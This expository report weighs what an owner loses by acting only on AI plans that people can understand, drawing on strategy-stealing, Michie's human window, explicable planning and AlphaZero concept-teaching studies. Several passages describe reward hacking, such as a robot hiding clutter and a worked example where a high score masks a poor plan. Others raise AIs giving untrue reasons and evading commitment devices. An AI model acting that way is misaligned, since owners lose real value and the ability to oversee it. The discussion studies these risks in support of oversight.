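# Requiring AI plans to be understandable to humans, and what it costs in performance

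## Why owners want to understand an AI's plans, and why that may cost them

A comprehension requirement is a rule that an AI may act only on plans that people can understand. Such a rule appeals to almost anyone who has to trust a machine with something that matters. But some of the best plans may be impossible for anyone to understand. The comprehension cost is the value that an owner, the person or organisation the AI acts for, loses by keeping to plans that meet the rule.

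Suppose Anna and Ben each own a freight company and run it with a copy of the same AI. The copies are equally capable, do what their owners ask, and hide nothing. Both owners ask for the highest profit over ten years. Ben lets his copy act on whichever plan it rates best. Anna reads every plan first and approves only those she understands, meaning she could explain to somebody else why they should work. Most weeks this makes no difference, because the AI proposes something like fuller containers or a cheaper fuel contract, which Anna understands and approves. Then both copies propose running half the fleet at a loss through a minor port for eight months, for reasons that rest on thousands of interacting forecasts. Anna asks for an explanation and gets an honest one, but she still can't see why the plan should work. She rejects it and keeps her ships on the old route, while Ben's company goes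 ahead with the plan.

Suppose the AI has found five plans, worth 40, 55, 60, 70 and 90 million in profit, and Anna can follow only the first three. She earns 60 million and Ben earns 90 million. If the profit figures are right, Anna can never do better than Ben, because he can choose any plan she can. But the 90 million plan might skip hull repairs that will have to be paid for in year eleven, after the period the owners asked about. In that case Anna may have lost nothing by refusing it, and may even come out ahead.

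### Where an AI's plans come from

In this report, a plan or strategy is a sequence of actions chosen to reach a goal. Strategy search is how an AI finds the plan that scores best. Some of the search happens in training, and some happens at the moment of decision, as when a chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies.

The most relevant kind of training here is reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, it settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings the most reward over the long run.

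The designers write the reward, and the system learns its strategy by trial and error. Training keeps a habit because it scored well, whether or not a person could state the reasons for it. That is how such systems come up with things people had not thought of, such as Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which Go players at first took for an operator's mistake.

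Much then depends on how closely the score matches what the owner wants. In chess the match is exact, because the owner wants a win and the only way to score +1 without winning is to break the game. Most things people want don't come with a score like that, so somebody has to write down an approximation. Suppose the robot's owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but rewards the robot for minimising visible clutter. The robot can then score very well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured goal in a way the designer did not want.

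This problem can arise even in games. A win or loss at the end of a long game can be too little for a learner to go on, so researchers add smaller rewards for steps that look useful. Dharna and colleagues point out that this replaces the true objective with a proxy. They also distinguish a badly chosen reward, which calls for a different reward, from a badly designed environment, where the reward is reasonable but the agent gets around the task through a bug or an omission. Fixing the second requires changing the environment. An owner who sees only the score can't tell whether it came from a good plan or from one of these flaws.

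An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, measures a chess player's strength from the results of games against other rated players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated d points above her opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points from their games, counting a draw as half a point. That is 50% for equal players, about 76% for a lead of 200 points, and about 91% for a lead of 400.

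Ratings can measure how far an AI has pulled ahead of its overseer, the person or trusted weaker AI that judges its plans for the owner. But a rating covers only one game, and judging plans takes a different skill from finding them. A club player can often follow a grandmaster's combination once it is on the board, even with no chance of finding it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) builds on this difference by relating skill at a particular task to general ability, with one curve for the overseer and another for the AI under oversight. It derives the best way to oversee from the slopes of these curves. So far the tests cover only fairly simple games.

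### What understanding a plan is good for

Anna worries about her AI's goals even though it is obedient, because it obeys only what she wrote down. She wrote "profit over ten years", but she also cares about the hulls in year eleven, her crews, and many other things she would think to mention only on seeing a plan that harms them. Reading the plan gives her a chance to notice the harm. In easy cases this takes no expertise. Anyone who learns that the robot plans to put the mugs under the sofa will stop it.

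Checking an AI's output gets harder quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI that drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the text does what the clients wanted. According to the same paper, people could rule out misalignment, where an AI pursues something other than what its owner wants, if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and were right every time they endorsed one.

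Anna's rule falls short of that on both counts. She learns the reasons for a plan, which is much less than everything the AI knew, and she can understand a plan and still be wrong to approve it. She also depends on the explanation being true. The example assumes that her AI hides nothing, but an overseer of a real system would have to ask whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the plan. So understanding plans catches some that serve the wrong goal, probably the cruder ones most reliably, but not necessarily all of them.

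Anna also has to answer to shareholders, an insurer and perhaps eventually a court, and "the AI rated it highest" would be a poor answer to any of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) disputes the claim that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete, because the claim relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and because safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. It also rejects the weaker claim that training an AI on users' ratings would be enough to protect oversight, since users could mark down outputs that undermine it. That would work only if users' preferences were a good guide to how well they oversee the AI, and the paper's evidence suggests they aren't.

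Someone can oversee a plan, in the sense of having the power to stop it, without understanding why it should work. But it is hard to see how she would know when to stop it, and anyone who has to justify a decision afterwards needs to know the reasons for it.

Understanding a plan also helps an owner change course later. People mention this reason least, but it may matter most over a long period. Suppose Ben's odd little port has made him rich over five years, and then a canal reopens or a rival closes. He doesn't know why the plan worked, so he can't tell whether either event should worry him. He can ask the AI to plan again, which will be enough if it is as good as it has been. But if he has come to doubt the AI, he is stuck, because by then he has no way to run the company without it.

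*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* contains a formal model of something close to this. Firms in an industry hand their strategy choices to private AI agents, which consider large catalogues of business models, predict how each would perform, choose one and learn from the result. The market converges on a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agents' forecasts are correct for the choices they make, but their beliefs about the other choices are never tested. The full title continues "Lock-in, and Human-Driven Strategic Renewal", and if renewal has to come from people, some of them must still understand the business well enough to see another way of running it.

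*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which people can protect themselves with a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that limits what the AI can do. The AI may later be clever enough to evade enforcement, so the device is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage. An owner who stops following the AI's plans and intends to take back control when something looks wrong is leaving that step until she is in a worse position to take it.

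### The strategy-stealing assumption

This would not be much of a dilemma if Anna could keep up with Ben. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, careful owners can roughly keep up with careless ones, and even with AIs that serve nobody.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In certain symmetrical two-player games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any move, then copy that strategy as if she were second. The argument works because any strategy available to one player is also available to the other.

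Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to the future of the world. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of resources, in expectation, end up going to things humans like. In the argument for this, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, humans divide into 99 groups, each of which gains influence as effectively as the AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so humans keep their 99%. The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of about the same size has a matching one that wins it a similar amount of flexible influence.

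Influence is "flexible" if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money. Humans need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal doesn't need this flexibility and could commit everything to that goal today.

The assumption looks plausible enough for gathering resources. Christiano says an aligned AI can copy an unaligned one exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account. The assumption is shakier elsewhere, and most of his post lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build smart AIs without learning to build aligned ones. A 1% minority might also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, which the majority has no way to copy. Spending could also matter. If humans put only a tenth of their resources into the long-run future and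 the AI puts in everything, the AI's 1% could turn into something like 10% of the influence. He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying the ways it might fail. He adds that a large majority could also stop the minority.

The eleven don't include the possibility that owners might turn down plans they can't follow. The closest is that people may have preferences about how they acquire resources, and an agent without those preferences could pull ahead. Requiring plans to be understandable is roughly that kind of preference. Wei Dai raised the problem directly in the comments under the post, objecting that an AI that performs only actions a human can understand can't "steal" a superhuman strategy. Even if such an AI serves its owner faithfully, it can't copy the best plan when she can't understand it.

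The long exchange that followed was partly about whether a person could check such a plan without understanding it. The objection immediately raises a second question for Anna. Until now she had asked only whether her rule keeps her safe. Now she also has to ask how much she loses by following it, and whether that loss grows as AIs become more capable.

Slower growth matters because it compounds. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives an analogy in which one side's money triples every year while the other's doubles. If the 1% in Christiano's starting point tripled every year and the 99% doubled, the smaller side would be ahead in the twelfth year. These rates are only illustrative, and nobody has shown that a comprehension requirement would slow an owner's growth by anything like that much. A sensible owner might accept losing a few percent of each plan's value, as she accepts paying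 for insurance, if the loss stayed at that level and didn't slow her growth. If the loss grew with every new generation of AI, she would be in the position of the side whose money doubles.

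## What the requirement demands and how its cost is defined

How much Anna loses depends on what she counts as understanding. Her test is whether she could explain to somebody else why a plan should work. Other owners could use a much stricter or much looser test and still call it a comprehension requirement.

### Five strengths of the requirement

From strict to loose, an owner could let the AI act on a plan only if the overseer

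- could have predicted the plan before seeing it
- understands the reasons for it unaided
- understands the reasons for it after some teaching
- can evaluate it with AI help, whether or not she grasps the reasons
- accepts it because the AI's earlier plans turned out well

Anna could have predicted that the AI would want fuller containers. She wouldn't have predicted a fuel contract with a supplier she had never heard of, but she sees the point at once. She understands a plan that depends on a quirk of customs law once a lawyer explains the law. She couldn't have predicted the minor-port plan, and she doesn't understand it even after an explanation. She might still evaluate it, for instance by having other AIs check the forecasts and simulate the eight months. If she can't do that, she can rely on the AI's record, as Ben does.

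The training method MONA keeps an agent to strategies its overseer can foresee, which is close to the strictest of these rules.

The distinction between understandable and evaluable plans comes from the 2019 comments under Christiano's post, where Issa Rice wrote it down and credited it to Wei Dai. Rice calls a plan understandable if a person can follow its rationale without any AI assistant, and evaluable if the person can assess the rationale by carrying out some procedure with AI assistants. Rice also allowed for plans that are "not even evaluable".

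Dai then separated two questions that Rice had combined, whether a person has help and whether she comes to understand the reasons herself. In Dai's view, someone who learns the reasons by questioning an AI or watching its video lectures understands the plan, while someone who takes part in a procedure that returns a score, without ever grasping the plan as a whole, has only evaluated it. Christiano replied that he doesn't use "understand" and "evaluate" this way.

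Dai wanted to rule out what he called Chinese Room scenarios, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Anna would be in that man's position if she followed a checklist that reliably sorted good shipping plans from bad ones but had no idea why it worked. Dai admitted that the distinction becomes unclear when the procedure involves other people, as it nearly always does in a company. Anna's fuel buyer may understand one part of a plan and her lawyer another, while nobody understands all of it. A strict comprehension requirement would probably rule out many plans that large organisations already make without AI.

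A plan that passes one of the five rules will usually pass the looser ones too, but not always. After watching the AI reroute her ships every March for three years, Anna could predict next March's route without knowing the reason for it.

An old case shows how much one step down the list, from understanding unaided to understanding after teaching, can affect performance. Donald Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) describes work at the University of Illinois in the 1970s on diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans, wrote rules from his own knowledge that diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases correctly. A program that worked out its rules from 307 already diagnosed cases got more than 99% right, misdiagnosing one plant. Jacobsen improved his own rules to 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's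 rules as his reference material.

Jacobsen would have misdiagnosed about 26 of the 376 plants using only rules he could write himself, but he misdiagnosed one using rules he learned from the machine. Michie also requires that the rules stay intelligible to the expert. His test is whether she understands them and can check them in her head. Adopting the rules is weaker evidence of intelligibility, since a pathologist might adopt them only because they score better.

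### The cost of the requirement

Let V be the true value of a plan to its owner, and let R be the score that the strategy search maximises. Let p be the plan with the highest R among all the plans the search can find, and q the plan with the highest R among those that meet the requirement. Then

comprehension cost = V(p) − V(q).

The search uses R in both cases because it has access only to R. V matters only once the owner experiences the consequences of the result.

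If R and V are the same, p has the highest true value of any plan, including q, so the cost can't be negative. With Anna's five plans, the cost was 90 − 60 = 30 million. If R and V differ, p still has the highest score, but a plan with a lower score can easily be worth more.

Suppose the search can find four plans:

| Plan | Score R | True value V | Overseer understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | no |
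| B | 9 | 9 | no |
| C | 7 | 7 | yes |
| D | 5 | 5 | yes |

Plan A is a case of reward hacking. Without the requirement, a search on R picks A, and the owner gets 2. With the requirement, it picks C, and she gets 7. The comprehension cost is 2 − 7 = −5, so the requirement gains her 5. If the search could use V instead, it would pick B without the requirement and C with it, and the cost would be 9 − 7 = 2.

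The cost also equals the drop in score from p to q, minus how much more the score overstates p than q. In the example, the score drops by 3, from 10 to 7. It overstates A by 8 and doesn't overstate C, so the cost is 3 − 8 = −5. An owner normally sees only the drop in score, so a company that reports losing 3 points to its comprehension requirement hasn't measured how much the score overstated either plan.

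Repairing the score would be a better remedy for plan A than the rule, though. If the owner could correct A's score to 2, she would end up with B, worth 9, while the rule gets her only 7. The case for the rule is that she often can't make this repair, because she doesn't know what is wrong with the score until a plan like A turns up.

The gain also depends on A being a plan she can't follow. If she can follow it, A meets the requirement and the search picks it, so the requirement has no effect and its cost under the formula is zero. A real overseer who understood A would probably notice that it was worth only 2 and reject it. Understanding can therefore protect an owner in two ways: it keeps out plans that nobody can follow, and it lets her judge the ones she can. The formula captures only the first, unless the owner writes the second into the requirement. The first works only if bad plans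 are hard to follow more often than good ones are, which isn't obvious, since anyone can follow the plan of the robot that hides mugs under the sofa.

Suppose the owner could have predicted only D, also understands C, and could also evaluate B. If the search ranks plans by V, the cost falls from 4 to 2 to 0 as she loosens the rule from prediction to understanding to evaluation. It can never rise, because each looser rule adds plans and removes none. If the search ranks plans by R, she gets 5 under the prediction rule and 7 under the understanding rule. Under the evaluation rule she gets 9 if her procedure exposes A, and 2 if it only repeats the score. If she relies on the AI's record instead, she gets 2, assuming the record gave her no warning.

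The definition compares p with the best plan that meets the requirement, which assumes that the search looks for such a plan. Anna, however, only vetoes what the AI proposes and then falls back on the old route. If the old route was the 40 million plan, her veto lost her 50 million, though the comprehension cost was only 30 million. An owner can avoid the extra loss by asking the AI for the best plan she would understand.

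### The human window

Before the soybean paper, Michie had already worked on the question of which plans people can follow at all, and his answer was the "human window". *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) starts from the usual aims of machine learning, which are to make information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper and faster to deliver, and adds that the user should find it intelligible.

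The best-known illustration is a chess endgame. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought to a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. It played king and rook against king and queen. The side with the queen wins this ending from nearly every position, and a chess master with the queen can ordinarily count on beating any opponent. Thompson had worked backwards through all four million or so positions and stored the best move for each in a table. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the program and repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was a winning one.

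The program's defense looked bizarre to Berliner and Day. Players learn never to separate king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection, but the program did so repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know the idea behind its play, but Thompson could tell them only that the move was in the table.

A machine can also play the ending with hardly any memory by starting from the rules of chess and searching ahead through every move and reply. It can print the whole search as its reasons, but that may run to millions of positions, far more than anyone could take in, whereas the table gives too little explanation. Michie and Johnston put the human window in a narrow band between these extremes, where a program needs about as much memory and calculation as a person can supply.

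In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino make this more exact by requiring that a person be able both to understand the method and to carry it out. Anyone could use a printed copy of Thompson's table, but the entries would mean nothing to them. Searching from the rules of chess is a method anyone can understand, but a person runs out of short-term memory after a few layers of moves and replies. Between these extremes, van Emden and Vellino describe programs that group positions into classes a chess player would recognise. Some attach a move to each class, while others attach a smaller goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, and search only as far as that goal. These programs need more memory than pure search but far less calculation, and a person could both understand them and carry them out.

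Van Emden and Vellino quote Michie's claim that a task has a spectrum of "equally complete and correct machine representations", which differ only in their balance of memory and calculation. If so, and if one of them falls inside the window of what people can understand, an owner can insist on that one and lose nothing in the quality of play. They also argue that the versions in the middle would be the cheapest to run, at least in an idealised market for computers, because adding more memory or more calculation brings diminishing returns.

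The result is nice, but it covers only one small endgame. Van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of 10^50 legal positions for the full game, which no table could hold. They imagine a grandmaster-strength program that works inside the window and can give reasons for its moves, but they don't claim to have one. Michie thought researchers would have to find out whether a window exists for each task. There may not be one for Anna's port plan, with its thousands of forecasts.

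Michie and Johnston expected the window to reduce performance, and wrote that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency". They thought this worthwhile because machines keep getting cheaper and people don't. That is a good argument if the sacrifice is in computing time, since the owner can buy more of it, but a much weaker one if the sacrifice is in the plan's quality. Cheaper machines won't turn Anna's 60 million plan into a 90 million one, and Ben can buy the same machines.

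They insisted on understandable plans only where a task is so hard that people and machines must solve it together, or where lives or the economy depend on it. They said a program that schedules jobs better than a human project director could be a complete black box.

Van Emden and Vellino illustrate the problem with a highly automated steel mill that the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed at IJmuiden in 1975 to raise output. Output fell instead, and consultants from British Steel blamed how the system interacted with its operators. In van Emden and Vellino's account, the operators couldn't make sense of what the line was doing under computer control, and were tempted to step in when it was running better than they could have run it. Then they learned to stand back, and failed to step in when intervention was needed. Although the controls were more accurate than the operators, the mill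 was less productive than mills with traditional controls. So a comprehension cost can be negative even if the score fairly measures the machine's own work, because the value of a plan also depends on how people work with it.

Teaching the overseer can move the window, but it doesn't always help. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a "cognitive window" with two limits, which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates as follows. A machine-made rule harms understanding if learning it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage, and it brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as the method the person could have used without it. This is a conjecture about human learners, but it gives a reason to doubt that an owner can always get from "understands unaided" to "understands after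 teaching" just by adding more explanation.

### Fitting people's expectations or correcting them

Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues, then at Arizona State University, have worked out what it costs a robot to make sense to a person watching it. The robot and the person may understand the task differently, so a plan that is best by the robot's understanding can look foolish to the person. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) describes two ways the robot can respond.

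One approach is explicable planning, in which the robot gives up its best plan for one closer to what the person expects. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) measures explicability as the fraction of a plan's actions that people mark as expected. A planner can then estimate this fraction for a new plan from its distance to the plans a person would expect.

The other is model reconciliation, in which the robot keeps its best plan and corrects the person's picture. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the person's picture that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in that picture too. Model reconciliation is close to the rule that the overseer must understand a plan after being taught, while explicable planning is close to the rule that she could have predicted it.

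Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two. Their planner, MEGA, looks for a plan the robot can carry out, together with a set of corrections that makes the plan the best one in the person's updated picture. Among all such pairs it picks the one that minimises

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan).

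The number α is how many corrections the designer is willing to make to lower the cost of the robot's plan by one unit. If α is zero, only the corrections count, and the robot behaves as closely as it can to what the person expects. If α is large enough, the robot follows its best plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it.

In one demonstration, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on an old map. The commander expects it to take a certain corridor, which rubble now blocks. Elsewhere, a collapsed wall has opened a shortcut. If the robot takes the shortcut, it must tell the commander three things: two stretches that used to be closed are now open, and the expected corridor is shut. It can instead take a slower route that is already on the commander's map, clearing some rubble on the way, and report only that the expected corridor is shut.

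They also measured the trade-off on maps like this one. On average, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections, balanced plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and plans that fitted the commander's map cost 16 and needed none. Doing what the commander expected therefore cost almost three times as much as following the best plan and explaining it. That ratio is rough because the averages come from different sets of maps, 124 for the best plans and 25 and 40 for the other two. With these averages in the formula, the planner would choose the expected plan for α below about 0.13, the best plan above 0.5, and the balanced plan in between.

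If the owner cares only about the cost of a route, the search score is the true value and the comprehension cost can't be negative. On these figures, the comprehension cost is 10.5 units if the commander must have been able to predict the plan. If she only has to understand it after teaching, the cost is zero, apart from having to tell her two or three facts.

The formula leaves out the computing time the planner needs to work out what to tell her. In a test where a robot barman mixes drinks for customers who don't know it can work one-handed, the time on one problem rose from about 19 seconds when the two pictures differed in two places to more than an hour and a half when they differed in ten.

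Chakraborti and colleagues also tested the plans on 27 people, who each saw 12 maps and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People asked for an explanation much less often when the plan was the best on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. People asked for explanations of the balanced plans about as often as for the robot's best plans. Both looked wrong to them, and the balanced plans' extra 3 units of cost only shortened the explanation.

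*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) summarizes further evidence that the corrections work, from studies with maps in which users understood such explanations and thought them necessary. It also describes a version for cases where the robot isn't sure what the person believes, so one explanation has to work for several possible sets of beliefs.

The harder assumption Chakraborti and colleagues make is that the person can compute as well as the robot, so that once she has the right map she can see which route is best. This is nearly true for a route through a building. It was not true for Berliner and Day. They knew the rules of chess and could see the whole board, so their picture of the game needed no correction, but they still couldn't follow the moves of Thompson's program.

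## Games and engineering designs: what machines found that people did not

In chess and Go, the score is exactly what the player wants, so requiring a machine's plans to be understandable to humans can't improve its results, at least while it plays alone. The requirement could lose it the game or make no difference. Games are a good place to find out which, because winning settles whether a strange plan was good.

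### Moves that experts took for mistakes

Since Thompson's demonstration in Toronto, programmers have extended his tables to every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. The longest forced win in these "tablebases" takes 549 moves against the best defence. A grandmaster can step through it, but for hundreds of moves the play seems aimless, and the only reason anyone can give for a move is that it keeps to the shortest path to mate.

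A player can refuse such a line without losing anything if she has another way to win. A win in 60 moves counts the same as a win in 30, so she still gets the full point if she can follow a slower winning route. If she can't follow any winning route, she draws and loses half a point. Berliner and Day repeatedly lost that half point, at least with the methods they knew at the time.

Go has far too many positions to list in a table, so AlphaGo had to estimate which moves were good. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, it played Move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players learn that a stone there gives the opponent too much territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

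Chess players had reacted similarly to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its play in the second game impressed Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating, and *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years. Experts mistook one of the program's strong moves for a slip of the operator's hand and another for the result of human help. If they had been able to veto its moves, they would presumably have rejected both.

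Go players usually explain Move 37 by what happened about fifty moves later, when fighting that had started in the lower left of the board reached the stone. The stone was just where AlphaGo needed it, and AlphaGo won the game. But players worked out this explanation from how the game went. It may not be why AlphaGo chose the move, since AlphaGo made the choice by searching through a huge number of possible continuations.

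A rule that allowed only moves people could have predicted would have excluded Move 37. Nobody knows how much, if at all, that would have hurt AlphaGo's results. AlphaGo won four of the five games, and the best ordinary move might have won the second game too. People can also find moves that AlphaGo thinks a person is unlikely to play. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a person, the same estimate it gave Move 37.

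### What players learned from the machines

Go programs now play far better than people. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 1,285 points leaves the weaker player about one point in every 1,600 games. The exact number means little, because engineers can measure ratings that high only by having programs play each other. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to another version of AlphaGo in 2017 and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

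People still learned from the programs. *Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual moves in Go stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine of the same type came out. The improvement exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

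Other things also changed in those years, so the rise alone doesn't show that the engine caused it. A natural experiment makes that explanation more likely. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the engine and didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used an engine to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Decisions improved after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before in the same position became more common and more closely associated with good play.

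It is less clear what the players learned. The share of their moves that match the engine's has risen steeply since 2017. Some of that rise must come from memorised openings, which a player can reproduce without understanding them. But memorised openings cover only the first few dozen moves, and novel moves can't come straight from memory, so the increase in good novel moves suggests that players also learned some of the ideas behind the engine's moves.

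The players also chose which of the engine's ideas to copy, so their improvement shows that some machine strategies are learnable, but not what share of them. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions under which people adopt a strategy from a machine and keep it. The strategy must be one that people rarely find by themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and they must be able to see that it works better.

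They tested this with 1,155 people on a game built to meet all three conditions. A player makes ten moves through a network whose links are worth anything from −50 to +400 points. The best strategy is to accept losses early, because they lead to the links worth 400. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in 15 all-human groups found the strategy. A learning program found it in under five minutes, after practising on 1,000 networks.

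In 15 other groups, three programs played alongside five people in the first generation. Each later generation consisted of eight people, who each picked a player from the generation before, watched that player's moves and copied them. They could see the players' scores but not which ones were machines. In 9 of the 15 groups, people were still learning the strategy in the fifth and last generation, four generations after the programs had played.

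The groups that started with machines were about 405 points ahead of the all-human groups in the second generation and about 229 points ahead in the fifth. The benefit lasted but shrank as people learned from other people. Between 30% and 50% of participants in the groups that started with machines wrote that one should accept losses. Others may have known this without writing it down, or may have copied moves without understanding the reason for them.

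The strictest rule from the last section requires that the overseer could have predicted the plan, and under it an owner would almost always miss this strategy. Under the rule that allows teaching, she would get it after watching a few games. However, this strategy can be stated in one sentence, unlike Anna's port plan. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a case where people haven't absorbed what a machine found. It solves problems at a superhuman level but hasn't given researchers new intuitions about them.

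### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to teach people what a machine has learned. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Most research that tries to explain AI systems deals with knowledge that machines and people share. Schut and colleagues looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked.

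Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a unit of knowledge and look for it in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes while examining a position. AlphaZero combines this network with a search through possible continuations, which records the line it chose and lines it rejected. For each concept, they look for a set of weights on the network's numbers that scores the chosen line above the rejected ones at every step. Many sets of weights would do this, so they take the sparsest to isolate one idea at a time. Other positions where the same weights separate the chosen line from a rejected one serve as examples of the concept.

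This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in several ways:

- They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would come from late in its training.
- They searched the parts of the network where AlphaZero's own games produced a wider variety of internal patterns than games by grandmasters did.
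- They tested whether a concept could be taught to another machine. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some examples and then faced new ones, and it had to learn more from them than from random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- They tested novelty by asking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

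Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed the last two steps. Schut and colleagues then tested 13 concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster got three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each, and tried to find the best continuation. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried to solve new ones on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

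| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 of 16, or 44%. The four together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They did better on 8 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

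The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the standard error of 0.12 that Schut and colleagues give looks too small. If 8 concepts went up, 2 went down and the changes add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.3. The gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors from zero, so the result probably isn't just luck, but it is weaker than reported.

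A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group. Nobody saw solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same test, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that grandmasters are harder to prime because they always look for non-obvious ideas. That is reasonable, but a grandmaster who has just scored 0 out of 12 has surely also learned something about the kind of test this is. The new puzzles may also have happened to be easier, since the puzzles were ordered at random. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

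One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were missing. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5, which provoked a black pawn into advancing to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

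A club player can follow that explanation, although even a world-class player didn't find the move. People can therefore be taught to understand a plan they could not have predicted, and here the teaching took one short paragraph. The concept behind the move may be harder to put into words. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common, and that their descriptions may miss some of it. A grandmaster could thus learn to find such moves, and explain each one, without being able to state the concept that connects them.

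The 13 concepts had all passed a test of teachability, so we can also learn little from them about the candidates that failed it. Many of those were probably noise or old knowledge, but some may be what makes AlphaZero so strong. Two other studies looked for familiar ideas inside chess networks. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) recovered many human concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from AlphaZero's internal numbers, although it had never seen a human game. The match was incomplete, and it doesn't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves.

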